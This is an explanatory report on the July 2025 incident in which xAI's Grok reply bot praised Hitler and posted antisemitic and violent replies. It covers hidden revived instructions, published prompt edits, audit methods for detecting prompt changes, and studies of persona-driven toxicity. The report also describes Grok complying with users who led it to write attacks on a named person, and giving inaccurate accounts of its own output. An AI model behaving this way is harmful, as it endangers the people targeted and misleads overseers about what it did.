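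There are several possible explanations for this. xAI may have started using the new prompt before it uploaded the file. It may also have changed something that it never published, as MS NOW suggests, and Musk's July 4 announcement suggests that some change was already live by then. Or the replies may not reflect any single change. Grok relied heavily on the sources it found, and Mowshowitz points out that it might have based its answer about Democrats on a partisan one.

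In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic, according to eWeek. The contrast with its later answers suggests that its behavior changed, but the comparison rests on very few answers to differently worded questions. Grok also had not moved uniformly to the right. That same weekend, it blamed Trump's budget cuts for the flood deaths, although MobileSyrup notes that he signed the cuts into law only as the floods were happening.

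| Period (Pacific time) | Published prompt | Revived instructions | Replies on record | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | May version | Not active | Calls claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic | eWeek |
| July 5 to 11 p.m. on July 7 | Rewritten by July 6 | Not active | Names "Jewish executives" and cites critics | MobileSyrup; Mowshowitz |
| 11 p.m. on July 7 to 3:13 p.m. on July 8 | Rewritten | Active | Praises Hitler, insults politicians, describes attacks on a named person | Czopek; 80,000 Hours; Saeedy |

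Grok's replies became much worse after the code update. Over the weekend before the update, the bot repeated an antisemitic claim in the tone of a summary and partly attributed it to others. On Tuesday, after the update, it endorsed mass murder in its own voice. This escalation and the overnight change in the Polish replies make xAI's explanation for Tuesday's worst output fairly convincing. However, xAI has not explained why the bot had begun to repeat claims about Jews in Hollywood before the update.

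The table has no period in which the revived instructions ran with the older public prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weekend rewrite made Tuesday's outbreak worse. The rewrite reportedly removed cautions about trusting X posts and search results, which could have made the bot more easily influenced by what users wrote. xAI could test this by running the same threads with each prompt, with and without the revived instructions.

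The end of the outbreak does not show what caused it either. In May, Grok's answers returned to normal soon after they changed. But in July, xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line, removed the revived instructions, reworked the code and launched Grok 4 within a few days, and any of these could explain the bot's better behavior afterward.

### Users, training and Musk's aims

Musk first explained the replies on July 9, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer. In software, a regression occurs when an update breaks something that used to work. The two explanations are compatible with each other and with xAI's report. Old instructions made the bot easy to lead, and many users clearly led it on purpose, as the hypothetical questions about Stancil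 show.

But users did not ask for everything the bot wrote. *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts* (Ha, 2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that Grok had merely been manipulated and called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* supports him, describing replies in which the bot used the number 88, a neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", without prompting, and others in which it brought up Cindy Steinberg on its own. The question that started the Hollywood thread was also neutral.

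These replies are hard to reconcile with Musk's explanation, but less so with the text xAI published. One of the revived instructions, which xAI did not blame, was that the bot "must mention" any news, backstory or world event related to a post. A model given that instruction might well bring up the floods, and with them the Steinberg account, in threads where no user had done so.

The name still had to reach the model, perhaps from earlier posts or from a search of X. An 80,000 Hours video suggests that this may have created a feedback loop in which the most shocking replies spread, Grok found them when it searched for what was trending, and its next replies grew more extreme. The video treats this only as a possibility because xAI has not explained in detail how the bot searches. If so, ablations on saved threads would capture only part of the problem, because the material Grok retrieved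 was changing during the day.

Several commentators doubted that a prompt could be the whole cause. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said he thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. Mowshowitz was confident that adding the line about political incorrectness to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. Both commented before xAI disclosed the revived instructions, so their doubts concern the weekend edit and do not directly address the instructions to mirror a post's tone and be engaging.

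Training must still have played some part. Messing notes that a model can imitate the worst people on the internet if it has seen their posts in training, and xAI trains Grok partly on posts from X. The same prompt lines might also have little effect on a model trained more firmly to refuse. xAI calls the cause independent of the underlying model, which can mean that the weights did not change on July 7, but not that they had no influence on the result.

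Another possible explanation is that xAI had recently changed the model's weights. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* discusses speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's June request for "divisive facts", but notes that retraining is expensive. It also reports a suggestion by Wyatt Walls, who had posted the February rule, that xAI had quietly switched the reply bot to Grok 4 before the launch. Over the weekend, the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 later turned out to look up Musk's opinions. An early switch could account for the odd replies of July 5 and 6 and for the normal behavior of the private chat. It does not explain why the Polish replies changed between Monday and Tuesday, and nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

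Others attributed the replies to Musk's political aims. Experts interviewed by The American Prospect (2025) agreed that he was almost certainly changing the system prompt, fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected examples), or both, to make Grok more right-wing. Gizmodo argued that Grok had not been hacked and was "just following orders". That is a fair description of the revived lines, which somebody at xAI must have written on purpose. The company said that only their return was an accident, and it did not disclose when it had used them or why it had retired them. However, even if xAI wanted a blunt and politically incorrect chatbot, there is no evidence that anyone there wanted it to praise Hitler.

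Grok's own explanations of its posts are weak evidence of the cause because, as in May, the model had no reliable information about what had changed. On Tuesday evening, Eastern time, its replies to users attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which conflicts with xAI's later report, and called the name MechaHitler "pure satire".

### Why the controls from May did not stop it

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor the bot around the clock, but this did not prevent the antisemitic replies in July.

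Publishing Grok's prompt on GitHub did not show outsiders everything the model received. Anyone who checked the file on July 8 would have found the weekend's rewrite and reasonably suspected the "politically incorrect" line, but the instructions that xAI eventually blamed entered through code it had not published.

xAI had promised to review prompt edits, but the July 7 change was a code update. xAI did not say whether anyone reviewed it, but a reviewer could have read every changed line without realizing that the update would bring back old text stored elsewhere. 80,000 Hours describes an engineer who performed an "unintended action" on the live code. xAI instead wrote that the change itself "triggered an unintended action", and did not mention any individual's mistake.

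xAI's monitoring was too slow. The company said its staff first noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8, hours after Polish users had begun to receive them. Even if they noticed just before noon, they left the bot running for another three hours. They could have switched it off or restored the previous day's code before they understood the cause. When xAI did act, it cited "increased abusive usage" as the reason.

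xAI wrote that it follows standard procedures before it changes the bot, but the detailed steps it described begin when it connects a new version of the underlying model. Staff first test the model alone, then test it with the bot's prompt and tools, using simulated users who resemble the people on X. The company did not say whether it ran these tests on the July 7 update. If only a new model triggers them, a code update that leaves the weights unchanged could skip them. And if the tests load the prompt directly from its file, they would miss any text that other code adds in live use.

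After the incident, xAI deleted the old instructions, added monitoring tools and pre-release checks, and re-tested the bot on simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered bad replies. On July 8, it had announced that it was acting to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Messing told Engadget that he would have wanted a hate speech detector on the bot's output in any case. A working detector could have blocked many of the antisemitic replies even if no one knew whether a prompt edit, old code or a hostile user had caused them.

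## What the published prompts and outside re-runs show

Much of the evidence about the two incidents comes from xAI's statements or from screenshots. Since May 16, 2025, xAI has also published Grok prompts on GitHub, so outsiders can read them, run them on Grok and compare the answers.

### A public record of edits

The prompts are in a repository called grok-prompts, which keeps every earlier version of its files. Anyone can open a saved change, called a commit, to see which words xAI added or deleted. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists what the repository held that November. It had prompts for the Grok 3 and Grok 4 chatbots, the button that explains a post, and the reply bot. It also had "injected prefix prompts", which xAI puts in front of requests sent through the API. The license lets anyone copy and reuse the files.

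Few other companies were this open about their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps but left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

xAI had presented openness as a principle even before it set up the repository. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, quotes a post by Babuschkin, since deleted, in which the engineer wrote that "we do not protect our system prompts for a reason", namely that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do.

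### Four edits in ten days

xAI changed the reply bot's published prompt at least four times between about July 6 and July 15. The July 8 edit is the easiest to measure, because AI Central's *How Grok was Freed* reproduces the commit with the lines around it. Its author was not sure that the text was genuine. However, it contains both of the instructions that PolitiFact, citing The Verge, quotes from the update over the July 4 weekend, so it probably is.

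The copy does not mark the deleted line, but the format shows which one it was. The commit's header records that seven lines became six, and GitHub normally shows three unchanged lines on each side of a change, so the deleted line must be the fourth. That line allowed the bot to make "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It has 20 of the about 215 words in the seven lines, so xAI deleted roughly 9% of this passage and a smaller share of the whole file.

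The commit also clears up an ambiguity in the press coverage. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*, a reposted Ars Technica article, quotes the line about politically incorrect claims together with the one about biased media, then reports that "late Tuesday, X removed that language". The commit that night deleted only the line permitting politically incorrect claims, so the bot still had the instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

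| Date in 2025 | Reply bot's published prompt | Known size of the edit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | First public version, with "You are extremely skeptical" and a limit of 750 characters | Not applicable | Volcengine |
| About July 6 | Allows "politically incorrect" claims; assumes media viewpoints are biased | 29 words in these two instructions; the full edit was probably larger | PolitiFact; AI Central |
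| July 8 | Permission for "politically incorrect" claims deleted | 20 words removed | AI Central |
| July 11 | Asks for more independence and less trust in secondary sources | Not reported | The Decoder |
| July 15 | Earlier version restored, including the permission | Not reported | The Decoder |

The press concentrated on the two July instructions about media and political correctness, but the May and July files differ in many other ways. In May, xAI's code gave the model a finished analysis of the post. In the July file, xAI told the model to search for itself, open web pages to verify what it found and use its X tools to read the thread. xAI also cut the length limit from 750 characters to 450. It may have made some of these changes in June, before the weekend rewrite. With so many differences between the files, comparing the bot's behavior under the two prompts cannot show that the 20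 words in those two instructions caused the change.

One of the published lines that xAI kept on July 8 is an instruction to respond in a "clear, direct, and formal manner". The model received this line at the same time as the revived instructions to match the tone of the user's post and be engaging. An obscene reply to an obscene post follows the revived instructions but violates the published one, which supports xAI's explanation of the antisemitic replies, that the hidden text drove the worst output.

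Another line includes the instruction to "never berate or refuse the user". Taken literally, this forbids the bot to turn down any request, including those for violent posts about Will Stancil. xAI blamed the bot's failure to refuse on the revived line about tone and did not mention that its published prompt also discouraged refusals. The instruction remained in the prompt after the July 8 edit. It may do little by itself, since xAI's developers presumably wrote it to stop needless refusals and the model's training also affects when it declines. But it would have been an obvious candidate for the ablations, and xAI has not disclosed whether it tested this line.

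A single permissive line in Grok's prompt was probably not enough on its own to produce "MechaHitler". AI Central blamed that line based on the commit that day, before there was evidence from Grok 4. As The Decoder noted, Grok 4's prompt contained the same kind of permission at launch, although xAI had just removed it for Grok 3. Grok 4 had other problems that month, which xAI treated with further prompt edits, but the press did not report another outbreak like that of July 8. Grok 4 is a different model, so the line may still have contributed to that outbreak.

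### Where the files and the live bot differ

The repository contains what xAI chose to upload. xAI had blamed the July replies on a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison searched the repository's history and did not find that line in any published version. He described the publishing process as manual and urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Until then, a file on GitHub could be older or newer than the prompt in use.

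xAI's July statement illustrates the delay. In it, xAI wrote that the new prompt for the bot "will be published" to the repository, so the company treated publication as a separate step to take later. The Future of Life Institute credits xAI with regularly releasing the "full text" of the prompts used across its products. For the 16 hours that mattered most, this was not true of the reply bot.

Asking a chatbot to print its instructions, as users did in February, is a less reliable way to check its prompt once the prompt has been published. A chatbot with search can return the public file even if its real instructions are different, which would make the file appear accurate. When a user appeared to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok at the time, Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

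xAI also seems to have stopped maintaining the repository. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from the autumn of 2025 gives September 2 as the date of the repository's last update. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last commit as six months old and rated the project's responsiveness "Inactive". xAI therefore made at least one more change late in 2025 and then none for about half a year. It is unlikely that the live prompts stayed the same for that long, given that the company edited one of them four times in ten days the previous July. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI.

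### The New York Times re-runs

In September 2025, The New York Times used the old prompts to measure how xAI's edits had changed Grok's politics. According to The Decoder, reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They sent the questions to Grok through the API, each time with one of the system prompts xAI had used on X. They also asked a business version of Grok that runs without those prompts.

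FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the main result. By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder says this second group "still leaned left", which doesn't mean the answers had moved. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, like the FlowingData quotation, says that answers on social issues became more left-wing.

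The advantage of this method is that it can hold everything but the prompt constant. In the notation used earlier, the reporters compared

P(answer | s_old, q; w) with P(answer | s_new, q; w)

where q is the survey question, w the model's weights, and s_old and s_new two of xAI's prompts. If q and w are the same on both sides, a lasting difference between the answers must come from the prompts. Comparing the live bot's replies from June with those from mid-July would not allow this conclusion, because Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9 and because users asked different things in different threads.

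The comparison isolates the effect of the prompt only if w stays the same, and published summaries of the test do not establish that it did. The Decoder does not state which Grok model the reporters used or whether they used one model throughout. If they matched each prompt with the model of its day, the July results mix the effects of the prompt and the weights. Even if they used one model throughout, the test does not quite recreate what The Decoder calls "older behaviors", because a newer model may respond to the May prompt differently than Grok 3 did.

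The Decoder also does not report how many times the reporters asked each question or how they judged whether one answer was to the left or right of another. Repeats matter because single answers could differ by chance. New England Public Media (2025) says the study examined thousands of answers. If the reporters had asked each question once under the four dated prompts that The Decoder mentions and the business version, they would have only 205 answers. They probably asked each question many times, unless the thousands include replies they collected from X.

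The headline count alone is weak evidence of a general shift to the right. Suppose that 21 of the 41 answers moved right, 14 moved left and six did not change. If each of the 35 moves had been equally likely to go left or right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 31% of the time. The division by topic is more persuasive, since random movement would not tend to push economic answers one way and social answers the other. The size of each shift would also help, but the summaries do not include it.

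The instructions quoted from the July prompts concern how to treat the media, when to search and whether to make unpopular claims. None of them mentions abortion, discrimination, taxes or any other policy, yet Grok's answers to most of the survey questions changed. Many of them moved to the left, which Musk, who had complained that Grok was too "woke", surely did not want. According to FlowingData, the Times read this as a limit on his ability to adjust Grok's behavior. A developer who had tested the July prompt only on questions about media bias would have missed most of these changes.

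Some individual answers changed substantially. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok said it could not judge whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics". Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The Decoder notes that several studies support the claim that right-wing violence in the United States tends to kill more people. The number of incidents and the number of deaths are different measures, but the prompt clearly changed what Grok presented as a finding, not just its tone. Grok also called the number of genders "potentially infinite" on July 8, but by July 11 it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff".

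The re-runs also have a weakness, because the one using the May prompt did not reproduce the answer about right-wing violence that set off the July changes. As far as the public record shows, the May prompt should still have been in use when the live bot gave that answer, which Musk complained about on June 17. But when the Times ran the May prompt through the API, Grok avoided the question. The difference could come from the wording, chance, an edit that xAI made between May 16 and June 17, or the search results and thread that the live bot had and the API did not.

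The survey questions were also all political, so they did not test whether the July prompts changed answers about baseball, the kind of effect users noticed in May.

Re-runs of the published files also cannot reproduce the July 8 outbreak, because those files never contained the revived instructions. xAI printed those 11 lines in its explanation, so an outsider could add them to the July prompt and test it on saved threads. The Decoder's account of the Times study does not mention such a test. It also gives no results for the clearest comparison in the repository, between the July prompt just before and just after xAI deleted the 20-word line. Comparing those two versions would separate the effect of the permission in that line from the effects of the rest of the rewrite.

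The Future of Life Institute found prefix prompts in the repository, which further complicate the results. If xAI was already inserting this text when the Times ran its tests, the model received it along with each historical prompt. An identical prefix would not invalidate a comparison between two prompts, though it might weaken or strengthen their effects. The prefix matters more for the business version, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". That version gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, and The Decoder concluded that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice. The result is good evidence that the slant came from the prompts and not just the weights. But "unprompted" may only mean without the prompts used on X, and the leftward shifts on social questions suggest that part of the result was not deliberate.

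The best-known example from the Times article came from the live bot, not a re-run. According to New England Public Media, a user asked the bot to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was low fertility rates, a favorite concern of his. The sequence makes it very likely that xAI changed something in response, but by itself it does not show whether xAI edited the prompt or how many other answers changed overnight.

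### Detecting an edit from the answers alone

Outsiders cannot examine old prompts if a company does not publish them. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) of Columbia University tried a method that needs only the chatbot's answers. They wanted outsiders to be able to notice when a company steers its model toward an ideology. They adapted Prompt Detective, a test Levin and colleagues designed to find out whether someone was using a stolen system prompt.

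The auditor begins with a small set of open-ended questions, asks each one k times and keeps the answers. Later, the auditor asks the same questions k times again. A separate program, an embedding model, converts each answer into a long list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The auditor averages the vectors from each date, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and measures how closely the averages point in the same direction:

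s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|)

This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and lower for vectors that diverge. Some divergence is normal because the model's answers vary. To find out how much, the auditor mixes the old and new answers to each question, deals them at random into two groups of k and calculates the similarity again. After many such shuffles,

p = (number of shuffles with a similarity of s or lower) / (number of shuffles)

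If the chatbot has not changed, grouping its answers by date should look like any random grouping. If p is below 0.05, the real groups differ more than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, and the result counts as a change. Shuffling within each question keeps differences between questions from affecting the result.

Kröger and Barkett first tried this on two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4, using short prompts they wrote from templates. In one set they gave the model a religious outlook, and in the other they made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory. They also included pairs of identical prompts to check for false alarms.

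| Experiment | Changed prompts missed | False alarms on identical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook, three models | 9 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory, three models | 1 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4 with xAI's prompt | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy experiment resembles the Grok incidents in that text about one topic changed answers about others. The added text was about a particular story, such as the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, while the questions were about inequality, education and other general political subjects. The test almost always detected a change. However, the prompts also told the model to let its sympathies influence its replies without mentioning them, so the effect was at least partly requested. Many of the templates also asked for a delicate or understated manner, so the test may have detected a change in style rather than in political opinion.

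For the Grok experiment, Kröger and Barkett took the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian slant. They added an instruction to favor traditional values and reworded several others to match. They could not use the prompt behind the May incident because xAI never published it. One of their five questions was whether companies should take public stances on moral issues. The test flagged all 37 comparisons between the original and altered prompts and none of the 13 between identical prompts.

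The test caught all 37 changes, but a test that misses 7% of such changes would still have about a 7% chance of doing that. The evidence on false alarms is weaker. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, the rate the threshold allows, has about an even chance of producing none in 13 trials. The 37 comparisons also all used the same pair of prompts, so they show that the method reliably detects one fairly heavy-handed edit, but not how well it would detect 37 different ones.

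xAI's real edits were subtler in places. The July 8 commit deleted one sentence, whereas Kröger and Barkett's version mentions Judeo-Christian ethics, limited government and biblical values in several instructions. Their "neutral" baseline also contained the permission to make politically incorrect claims, because xAI had kept it in the Grok 4 prompt. Anyone who has the two versions of the July file could run the test on them. The paper does not state how many answers per question or how many shuffles it used, which a researcher would need to know to judge how small a change the method can find.

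The test's sensitivity is also a problem. As Kröger and Barkett acknowledge, Levin and colleagues found that even a typo in a system prompt can produce a detectable change in the answers. The test can show that the answers are different, but someone still has to read them to learn whether they have become more right-wing, more hateful or merely shorter. The method is therefore more useful for flagging changes than for measuring harm.

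Regular use would also produce false alarms. An auditor who ran the test weekly at the 0.05 threshold would expect two or three a year from a chatbot that never changed, with about a 93% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss smaller changes. The authors note the problem but did not test the method over time.

Even so, this monitoring could catch changes that never reach the repository. In principle, it would have detected the revived July instructions, since the test works the same way whether new text comes from the prompt file or from old code. But the auditor would have had to tag the reply bot itself, preferably under the same few test posts each time. Questions sent through the API would probably not have detected the change that day, because xAI wrote that its other services were unaffected.

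## Why one instruction can change unrelated answers

Kröger and Barkett could detect an edit to a system prompt from answers to questions that the edit did not mention. Their test shows that the answers changed, but not why text about one subject should affect replies about another. To explain this, it helps to split the model's input more finely than before. Let s be the system prompt, c the thread together with any retrieved material, x the user's post and y the reply. The reply is a random draw from a probability distribution:

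y ~ p(y | s, c, x)

Suppose a developer replaces s with an edited version, s′. For a given post and thread, the size of the change is

D(c, x) = ½ × Σ |p(y | s′, c, x) − p(y | s, c, x)|

where the sum runs over all possible replies y. D is 0 if the edit makes no difference and 1 if the two prompts never lead to the same reply. It also sets a ceiling on harm. If D is 0.02 for some post, the edit can raise the chance of an insulting reply to that post by at most two percentage points.

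The same system prompt accompanies every post, so an edit can shift replies to posts the developer never thought about. A small edit can also have a large effect because the model gives each candidate token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. Adding b to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by e to the power b, and the number of edited words does not appear in this formula. If an edit adds 5 to the score of an opening word that had a probability of 0.1%, the probability rises to about 13%. When the model picks that word, the rest of the reply builds on it.

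An edit does not have to change unrelated answers, and D could be close to zero for every post outside the edit's subject. But an edit could plausibly change them in four ways. The model may obey an instruction where it does not apply. A line about style may shift the bot's whole persona. An instruction to mirror the thread may amplify hostile posts. A new line may outweigh an older safeguard. Several of these can happen at once, and the experimental evidence is much better for some than for others.

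### How much irrelevant text can do

Models can be sensitive to text unrelated to the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that would change a model's scores on tests in subjects such as mathematics and medicine without mentioning the subject. A second model wrote 24 candidate prompts, and a filter rejected any that contained task-related words (for mathematics, these included "number" and "calculate"). The researchers scored the candidates, had the second model write 24 variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The tested model's weights stayed the same throughout.

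On two of the four models, the winning prompts beat the best of seven standard general-purpose prompts by about 8 and 13 percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks. On the other two models, they did no better. Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that steered models toward the first option in multiple-choice questions, or toward even numbers in arithmetic, without telling them to. These prompts usually worked better than direct instructions.

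The experiment shows how much irrelevant text can change a model's answers, but an ordinary edit would probably have a smaller effect, because each winning prompt was the most powerful of up to 96 candidates. Some of the prompts were also more relevant than they looked, since the researchers asked for themes of misdirection when they wanted wrong answers. Some of the reported sensitivity may also come from the scoring. Batorski and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that rigid answer matching can exaggerate sensitivity, for instance by marking a correct answer wrong when a prompt changes only its format.

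### An instruction obeyed where it does not apply

An instruction has a content and a scope, meaning the cases in which its author wants the model to follow it. People often leave the scope out, and the model's training then determines how widely it applies the instruction. Let g(c, x) be the probability that the model applies a new instruction to a given post, and let q be the distribution of replies when it does. As a rough approximation,

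p(y | s′, c, x) = g(c, x) × q(y | c, x) + (1 − g(c, x)) × p(y | s, c, x)

In this approximation, D can never be larger than g. An edit stays local if g is close to zero for every post outside its subject. The February rule about sources on Musk and Trump apparently worked this way, because it contained a condition that most questions did not meet. In May, g must have been high even for posts about baseball, either because the edit's text required the model to apply it to them or because the model applied it too widely.

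*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest controlled evidence. The study tested six commercial models with 50 descriptions of people, covering race, religion, politics, health, union membership and sexuality. In one condition, the system prompt told the model that the user was, for example, a Christian, and to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". In another, the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and the user wrote "I am a Christian". A control condition left the identity out.

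In one task, six models ranked four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant. The user's identity has no bearing on these rankings, but when the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered in a stylized dialect and ranked case C above case B. When the user stated the same information, it wrote in standard English and ranked B above C. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings differed more from the control condition when the identity was in the system prompt than when the user stated it.

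Some models also applied the prompt's description of the user to themselves. Replies occasionally began with phrases such as "As someone living with a chronic condition", although the condition was the user's. Neumann and colleagues saw this mostly in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, two of the smaller models.

In their other task, the researchers asked for a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups and used a separate program to score how negative it was. For each described group, they measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all audiences, then averaged these gaps. The table shows how much larger the average gap was when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

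| Company | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, told a socialist that political centrists help preserve economic inequality, and told a nationalist that centrists lack courage. When the user stated these identities, both descriptions were mild and nearly identical.

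Neumann and colleagues attribute the differences to the position of the information, but their two conditions also differed in wording. Only the system prompt contained the sentence about staying true to the identity, so the results may reflect the effect of that sentence regardless of its position. This matters little for understanding prompt edits, since a developer could easily add such a sentence to make a chatbot more relatable without expecting it to affect answers about organ transplants. The measure is also sensitive to extremes, because a single very negative description among the 50 audiences widens the gap for that group.

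For GPT-4o mini, the extra sentence and the different position together made almost no difference to the average gap. A developer who tested an edit only on that model would conclude that it was harmless in this respect and would be wrong about OpenAI's larger model.

Kröger and Barkett's conspiracy prompts had a similar effect, but their questions were all on political themes. Neither study tested whether an instruction about politics affects answers about sport, as one did in May.

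The closest laboratory parallel to the May incident involves a change to a model's weights. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, after researchers edited facts stored in it, often produced text about the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union instead of responding to its prompts. Those subjects matched the edits. Repeated off-topic replies are therefore not a sure sign of a prompt edit, although how quickly the South Africa replies started and stopped still points to one.

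### A style line that changes the whole persona

Developers often write instructions about tone as if tone were separate from content. A language model learns both from the same text, in which people who write in a certain way also tend to hold certain opinions. One simple way to describe the consequences is to treat the model as a mixture of possible speakers:

p(y | s, c, x) = Σ P(k | s, c, x) × p(y | k, c, x)

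Here k stands for a kind of speaker, such as a reference librarian or an abusive internet poster, and the sum runs over all kinds. A line about style makes some speakers more likely, which makes their other habits more likely too. This is a simplification, since a network does not contain a list of characters, but it shows how several mild lines could together have a large effect.

Suppose the abusive poster starts with a probability of 0.1%, and each of three style lines multiplies its odds by ten. One line raises the probability to about 1%, two to about 9%, and all three to about 50%. Someone who tested each line separately would see increases of less than one percentage point. xAI blamed three lines jointly for the July replies, which would be consistent with this arithmetic.

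Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how deeply different kinds of instruction alter a model's calculations. They ran 100 general questions through 17 open models, with and without each of 20 short system prompts, and compared the numbers that each layer produced. A layer is one of the successive stages of calculation between the input and the next token. If X and Y are tables of these numbers with and without the prompt, after subtracting the average of each column, their similarity is

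CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA (centered kernel alignment) is 1 if the two tables have the same structure and 0 if their structures have nothing in common. Usama and Chang counted a layer as altered if its average similarity fell below 0.95.

Such a drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When the prompts were identical, the similarity averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The paper puts the threshold roughly 300 standard deviations below that average, but by these figures it is about 16 below, which still supports that conclusion.

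| Type of system prompt | Average share of layers altered in the 14 smaller models |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format of the answer | 44.5% |
| Restriction to a subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety and refusal | 7.3% |
| Minimal, close to no instruction | 4.9% |

The pattern was similar in larger models. In LLaMA-3.1-70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of the layers, while safety prompts altered 9.1%. Personas with more unusual voices had larger effects. The Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61.2% of layers on average, and the kindergarten teacher prompt altered 36.2%.

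Prompt length does not explain the gap between personas and safety instructions, because the safety prompts were slightly longer (15.0 tokens on average, compared with 13.8). Usama and Chang also report no significant correlation between length and effect across categories, but this is weak evidence. The correlation was 0.4 with a p-value of 0.505, which matches a sample of five data points, presumably one for each category. A sample that small was unlikely to reveal a relationship even if one existed.

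The study is good evidence that a short line about character can reach far into a model's calculations, but weaker evidence that it changes what the model says about other subjects. Answers differed more in wording in models with more altered layers (a rank correlation of 0.76 across the 17 models), but this compares models, not types of prompt. A change of style alone would also reduce the overlap in wording. To check whether the altered layers mattered, Usama and Chang replaced the contents of the five most affected layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the amount of code in the answers more than replacing the five least affected layers did. They used only ten programming questions per model.

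The same edit could also have almost no effect on one model but far-reaching effects on another. Averaged over all 20 prompts, the share of altered layers ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) connects personas to harmful replies more directly, by comparing replies under different assigned personas while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. When the persona was a dictator, toxicity rose markedly above the default level in Qwen and DeepSeek but hardly changed in Tencent's Hunyuan. The dictator persona is extreme, and xAI did not assign it to Grok. But Hunyuan's result suggests that a model's training can keep a hostile persona from producing hostile content, which agrees with Mowshowitz's view that the July wording would not have had the same effect on every chatbot.

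Even a harmless-sounding character can be risky after certain kinds of training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code under a "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also gave misaligned answers when the prompt described "a maximally truth-seeking AI".

### Matching a hostile thread

An instruction to match the tone of a post makes the reply depend more strongly on c and x, so strangers partly determine how the bot behaves. A system prompt with this instruction could pass a test on polite posts and fail on rude ones.

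In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues tested something close to this. They had six models write replies in place of 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. The models came from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek and ranged from about 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model saw the conversation that the person had answered. One version of the prompt gave only the person's political leaning, on a scale from left to right. The other contained the person's username, profile text and 30 earlier posts. Both ended with an instruction to reply "according to your profile".

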